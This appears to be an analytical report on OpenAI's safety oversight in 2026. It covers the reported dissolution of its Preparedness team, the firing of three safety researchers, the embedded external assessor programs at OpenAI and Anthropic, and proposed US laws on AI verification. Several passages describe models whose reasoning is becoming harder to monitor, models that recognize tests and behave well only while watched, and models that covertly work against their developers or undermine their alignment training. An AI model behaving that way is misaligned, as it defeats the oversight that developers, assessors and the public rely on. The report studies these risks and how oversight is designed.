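OpenAI's best-known internal testers belonged to its Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its risk areas, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

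OpenAI disputed this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article. The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

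In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different dangers. The accounts conflict over whether those people still make up a team, though this may be partly a difference in wording.

It could still matter to OpenAI's board committee. Constantin's article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. For example, a model might be fairly good at finding software flaws, working alone for days and deceiving people. Each ability might seem tolerable in a separate report, but someone who had read all three reports would worry about the combination. On OpenAI's account, Jain is well placed to notice this. But the committee would then depend heavily on one executive, whereas a team has several members who might speak up.

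If the Preparedness team still owed the directors a monthly report in July, the reorganization may have changed who writes it or whether anyone does. The spokesperson's statement did not address this or whether the Safety and Security Committee had a say in the reorganization.

OpenAI can reorganize such groups as it likes. It dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later broke up another group, which it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of benefiting all of humanity. It moved the group's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". There can be good reasons for each of these changes, but a committee that has learned which team to ask about a problem may find that the team no longer exists a few months later.

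### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9, the company called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe the information or say what the researchers had done with it.

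All three had worked on problems that OpenAI's safety committee would need to understand. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry and had studied why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested models for misaligned behavior and had also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry.

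Accounts of the conduct in question differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that "talking to METR" was his job and that he received no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the inquiry while it was under way, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood.

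Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said he had discussed this with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case involved an email inbox that an executive had given her access to for recruiting. She said that she later asked the IT department to remove the access, that it didn't, and that she then accidentally opened a sensitive message because her mail program had mixed the two inboxes. She said she told the executive within minutes.

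The three also denied giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for an article about model designs that are harder to monitor. There were also rumors about a memo to the board, but the three said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The security staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

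A company that guards dangerous technology has good reason to object to disappearing messages, which leave no record if something leaks. But many people use them out of habit, and their use doesn't show that anyone passed on a secret. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers called the company's reasons pretexts, which OpenAI repeatedly denied. The researchers may have broken rules in good faith, and OpenAI may have enforced them more strictly because it disliked how closely the researchers worked with outsiders.

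The public cannot tell, because OpenAI has the evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded more broadly that AI companies alone decide, for now, what people learn about their safety incidents. The board committee could find out much more. For instance, if Wang asked to have her email access removed, the IT department should have a record of the request, and a director could settle that part of the dispute in an afternoon.

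### The letter to three oversight bodies

On October 8 the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They said they chose these bodies because they were responsible for overseeing safety and the firings were directly relevant to that work.

The fired employees did not ask for their jobs back, but they wanted OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, and not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning it. They also urged the company to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. Finally, they asked it to commit publicly to open discussion and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

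The letter's title, "OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own", comes close to directly denying that internal safety committees make independent oversight unnecessary. The authors had just lost their jobs and were defending their conduct, so the letter may be biased. But all three also had a professional interest in believing that internal safety work was enough, since they had been doing it. They had also started arguing for better monitoring before the dispute. In a July 2025 paper, they and researchers from other organizations argued that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal risks but may not remain possible.

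In the summer of 2026, two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found gaps in it.

The Mission Advisory Council is the least familiar of the letter's recipients. OpenAI has apparently never described it in public, and nobody outside the company seems to know who sits on it or what it can decide. The researchers described it as responsible for safety oversight and wrote that everyone on the email thread knew how unusual the Hugging Face investigation had been. This suggests that the council is an internal body whose members knew something about the company's safety work. It is probably not the Mission and Strategy Committee, the group of nonprofit directors who must be available to California's attorney general, since that committee has a different name and the 2025 agreement defines its role.

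None of the three bodies seems to have replied publicly by early December 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Management therefore answered a letter that the researchers had addressed to the people who are supposed to oversee it.

The committee's members may have investigated privately, and they had good reasons not to discuss individual employees in public. They could still have said that they had examined the dismissals, and whether they were satisfied, without revealing anything personal. Even a two-sentence reply would have shown outsiders that the committee was paying attention.

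### Staff doubts about the strongest models

Disagreement inside the company continued after the dismissals. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown these models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use only.

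OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Six days later it suspended the general release of new advanced models.

Korbak and his co-authors mention a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed, so concern among the staff was not limited to a few people talking to journalists. Employees can be wrong about risks, just as executives can, but a safety committee ought to know how widespread such doubts are and what evidence they rest on. It could survey staff anonymously before each major release and compare their answers with management's briefing.

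### What protection for staff adds to a committee's independence

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), prohibits retaliation against employees who complain and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Employees can also use the company's anonymous hotline, which dates from April 2024.

OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some issues may go to the board's Audit Committee. The company's summary of the policy does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, although its 2024 response to the "right to warn" letter cited that committee as an avenue for concerns. An engineer who reports a dangerous test result might reasonably expect it to reach the directors responsible for safety rather than the Audit Committee. *How to design an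 AI ethics board* (2023) suggests that an ethics board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, and OpenAI's safety committee could do the same.

Such rules mainly cover formal complaints. California's SB 53 similarly protects safety staff at large developers who report a serious danger to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Korbak and Balesni, however, said they were doing their ordinary jobs, which involved talking to outside researchers. METR is not a government agency, so talking to it would not normally count as reporting to one. OpenAI also still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets, and people can easily disagree about whether a useful technical explanation reveals one.

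Weak protection for safety staff also weakens the committee. If a tester thinks a frank answer could cost her job, she may round down her estimate of a risk or leave out failed attempts that she blames on a crash. The directors would then base their independent decision on a report shaped by her caution. Better protection for staff would therefore give the committee better information, but it would not change who appoints the directors or let outsiders check their work.

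A fairly easy remedy would be to give the committee a say in certain dismissals. OpenAI could still suspend someone immediately if it suspected a leak, but it would have to show the committee its evidence before firing anyone who tests models or works with outside evaluators. Boards often protect the head of internal audit in a similar way. The committee may already have this power under its unpublished contract with the company, since dismissing METR's main contact could well count as an action on safety and security.

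The rule would have drawbacks. Part-time directors are poorly suited to judging employment disputes, and an employee who expected to be fired for poor work might raise a safety concern to avoid it. Limiting the rule to a small group of staff would keep the number of cases manageable. Clear written rules on what employees may tell outside evaluators, and through which channels, would prevent some of these cases. The three researchers asked for such rules, and OpenAI should want them too, because they would make real violations easier to prove.

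## Outside assessors and proposed laws in the second half of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders began to say openly that the company could not handle the risks of advanced AI alone. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, published an essay on September 6. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable.

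In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back from further scaling when necessary but could not do it alone, and that broader measures, including international coordination, would have to enforce formal safety standards. Pachocki had first-hand experience of internal oversight because he sat on the first version of the Safety and Security Committee in 2024.

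But his argument seems to be mainly about competition, and a developer could want binding standards for its competitors and still dislike having auditors in its own offices.

On September 12, Sam Altman promised to embed independent evaluators at OpenAI, just after Dario Amodei had promised to do the same at Anthropic. According to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators at OpenAI would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings.

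On September 23, Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing models and assessing risks, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he told the Council. A chief executive is unlikely to reject the substitution claim much more clearly than this. But in the same speech Altman offered OpenAI's past restraint as a reason for confidence, saying that it had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again.

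By then OpenAI had become less specific about the evaluators. On September 22 it announced that outside groups could assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms for access. Evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work. It also published seven principles for assessors, including giving the developer time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

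### Why assessors wanted to be inside the company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already drawn on access to several companies' most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose nonpublic information. Most other outside testers had seen only nearly finished models shortly before release.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models since at least 2024, gave three reasons why this was inadequate. A model can do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests and may behave well only while watched.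 Apollo pointed out that testing a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

As an example of what an insider could check, Alexander Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said a developer should be able to state whether a model ever tried to undermine its own alignment training. At present, he said, the public relies on companies to look carefully and report truthfully, and recent incidents suggested they would do neither by default. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article, reports his remarks. Evaluators welcomed the companies' offers but wanted the details settled, ideally by law, so they would know whether they were independent watchdogs or contractors. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also set conditions for the two companies,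 according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records |
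| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

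METR's assignment is the most likely to settle whether internal review is enough. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can set its own priorities within that one training run. Finding something important that the staff didn't know about would be direct evidence against the substitution claim, while a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence for it. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover its monitoring systems.

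Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting control, that strong tests can't provoke the models into trying, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that anyone reading the models' reasoning could detect an attempt. This approach is sensible because each claim could turn out to be false, while a general request to "review our safety work" would be much easier to satisfy with a vague answer.

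Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its six-week assessment begins in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what it did not receive.

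### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

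Apollo is also restricted in how it uses conversations. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, and the right to report a refusal makes the rule harder to abuse.

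A more serious restriction in Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The research prototype that led the July attack was one of these models. If Transluce found a similar problem in another internal model, it couldn't tell the public.

It could, however, tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted report. Management usually writes the reports the committee receives, but it will not write this one. The assessor can find a dangerous flaw and the committee can halt a release, so they are much more useful together than either would be alone.

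The committee is also the last resort in disputes between Transluce and OpenAI over access or redactions. Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. This is better than leaving the final decision to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But most of the committee's members probably still sit on OpenAI's board, so Transluce would be appealing largely to the company's own directors.

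OpenAI's rules also require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and they include cooling-off periods, which normally limit how soon people can move between an assessor and the company it assessed. These rules matter most for Goodfire. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI described its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may be very good for safety, but a firm that reports mainly to the developer isn't providing independent oversight as defined at the start.

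### Criticism of the program and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

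Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of assessors and credited OpenAI for acting voluntarily, but concluded that it had not met Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI did not mention what Altman had said on September 12 and instead presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

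OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

This reply is partly convincing. A company's chat system contains salaries, medical leave and plans for unreleased products as well as discussions of safety, so it would be reasonable to let assessors search only some of it. After the dispute over Korbak's communications with METR, the list of approved employees also makes clear who may talk to assessors. But the list could discourage conversations with the people assessors would most like to meet, because an engineer who has noticed something wrong and isn't on the list now has to tell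 the company that she wants to talk.

The lack of standards also doesn't explain why the program differs from the promise. Standards were just as lacking in September, when Altman offered evaluators the same access as employees.

### Anthropic's program

Anthropic began with Accenture, a large consulting firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), it announced that Faculty, an AI business Accenture owns, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

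Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator because it is also a major Anthropic customer. Constantin reports that it already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic is also paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company admitted this wasn't ideal and that money from a common pool or from government would be better, though no such fund existed.

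A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or hold equity in it. METR meets this standard much better than Accenture does.

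Anthropic described all this as a complement to its own work. It wrote in September that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable". It wanted them for much the same reason that Toner gave the Senate for auditors in 2024, namely that they can examine evidence too sensitive to publish and tell the public their conclusions.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

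The first large product of this approach appeared on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

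METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the current speedup to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The factor of two matters because it counts as a warning under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had already passed that threshold.

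Anthropic's public Risk Report in August had put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

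In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR raised a doubt that Anthropic's staff had also written down, so it did not find a danger they had missed, but the public learned of the doubt. A committee inside Anthropic could have read both versions of the report and still had no reason to tell anyone that they differed. This is a separate argument for outside oversight, and it would hold even if a company's own reviewers never missed anything.

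The public still had to take a lot on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, because faster competitors would make the problem worse. METR could share its main conclusions freely and say which kinds of evidence it had been unable to discuss. It had far more time at Anthropic than in its August inquiry at OpenAI, but could publish much less of the evidence behind its conclusions.

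### Embedded assessors on the six tests

OpenAI's committee is weakest at letting outsiders check its record, which is where embedded assessors are strongest. Apollo and Transluce will describe their methods, their limits, and what they were unable to see. The committee has published nothing comparable about any of its reviews.

Outside assessors see more than earlier outside testers did, and probably more raw material than most directors read, but the developer selects much of it. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models during its eleven weeks, and at OpenAI it will begin with a single training run.

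The developer also decides who the assessors are. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable checks before giving outsiders access to confidential information, but the same power would let OpenAI exclude a well-informed critic. If one of the researchers it fired in October joined an assessor, OpenAI would decide whether confidentiality concerns ruled that person out.

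Transluce and METR both refuse payment, which removes the simplest conflict of interest, but assessors still depend on the company for their next invitation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for good terms for the next one. METR admitted to a similar pressure in August.

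Resources are also a problem. Six people working for four months is a serious effort by the standards of AI evaluation, but it is very small compared with the work of a company whose agents do more than its staff. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human working day in September. Apollo warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

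No assessor at either company appears to have the power to stop a model. They can warn the committee or, within limits, the public. A warning may be enough when a company cares about its reputation and the problem is easy to explain, but it would be less effective if a competitor were launching a model the following week.

### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

A developer can end a voluntary program whenever it wants. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's October dismissals had exposed the risks of self-policing. Several proposals would impose a legal duty instead, though they differ in how much choice they leave the developer.

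| Proposal | Who would pick the reviewer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, US House | The developer, from licensed private bodies | Introduced in July 2026 |
| SB 813, California | The developer, if it wanted legal protection | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut's AI law | The developer, from up to five approved bodies | In force as a pilot program |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate | Nobody, since a federal program would run the tests | Introduced in September 2025 |
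| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body under a federal agency | Proposed in an article |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer would choose an insurer | Proposed in an essay |

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would audit how a developer manages risk and report to federal overseers. The idea draws heavily on the work of the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government decides how safe is safe enough, and private bodies compete to check whether developers meet that standard. Supporters think these bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency and update their methods faster.

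California's SB 813 and Connecticut's law give developers an incentive to get certified instead of requiring it. The California bill would have protected developers from some lawsuits if an independent verification organization (IVO) had certified them. In Connecticut, certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully shield it. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to have an outside audit but let it choose the auditor. AI Frontiers calls this the main flaw in all these schemes, as it would have been in California's vetoed SB 1047. Suppose five licensed bodies compete, and one rejects a third of the safety plans it sees while another rejects almost none. A developer in a hurry will hire the lenient one, and the strict one will lose customers until it relaxes its standards or closes.

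Supporters can answer that the government would revoke the license of a body that approved everything. That would work if officials could tell a lenient auditor from one with careful clients. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, doubts they could do this without running their own tests, which would duplicate the auditors' work.

Under another version, "private governance", all of a body's members would lose their protection from lawsuits if one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the body's certification. This would give them a reason to join a strict body and monitor each other. Thomas points out that this pressure weakens when a body has only a few members, and there are few frontier developers.

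It would be simpler for the overseer to assign an auditor to each developer and fund the audits with a fee on all developers. The auditor would then gain nothing by being lenient, except perhaps the goodwill of a possible future employer, and cooling-off periods could deal with most of that. Anthropic's preference for pooled funding is consistent with this approach.

### A federal testing program

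Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would replace hired assessors with a new Department of Energy program to test the most advanced models. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

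Under this bill, a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient tester, and testers wouldn't need the developer's invitation. The department also has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, which partly addresses the worry about leaks. Expertise is a harder problem, because government pay and hiring rules make it difficult to attract people who could earn far more at the companies they would be testing. An understaffed program could either delay harmless models for months or approve dangerous ones after a superficial check. A federal program would also answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to favor or punish a particular company.

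### Self-regulation under a public supervisor

Thomas would give more of the work to the industry. His model is FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA, which writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and can change them. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

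For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every large developer to join a similar body, probably an expanded Frontier Model Forum. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk would have to submit further test results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and impose fines, and the agency might be able to go to court if the forum did nothing.

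This would address the problem Pachocki raised, because if every company had to follow the same rules, none would fall behind its competitors by being careful. It would also write some of what developers know about their own models into rules for everyone.

The members might agree to go easy on one another. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, all of them rich and politically influential. Competitors have a reason to report each other's violations, but they all want rules that aren't too expensive to follow. Thomas acknowledges this danger and suggests strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. The scheme would depend heavily on that agency, so it is closer to independent oversight with industry help than to ordinary self-regulation.

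### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance because an insurer has its own money at stake, but this incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers in the United States together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government has to insure losses above that. If an AI policy had the same limit, the insurer would bear only a thousandth of the loss from a $500 billion accident. It would take great care to prevent ordinary accidents but have little financial reason to worry about the worst ones, which frontier safety committees exist to prevent.

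Insurers would also need to know how to recognize a safe developer. Thomas argues that cybersecurity insurers made their customers safer only after decades, by requiring basic precautions such as installing updates promptly. Similar requirements might have helped OpenAI in July, when it ran dangerous tests without some of its own monitors. But an insurer couldn't use them to determine whether a new model was hiding its abilities.

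### Where the bills and the developers stand

Neither federal bill appears to have passed either chamber of Congress by early December 2026. The largest developers' positions on the bills are also unclear. Altman's support for international standards and Anthropic's support for verifiable accountability are compatible with either bill but don't commit the companies to supporting one.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
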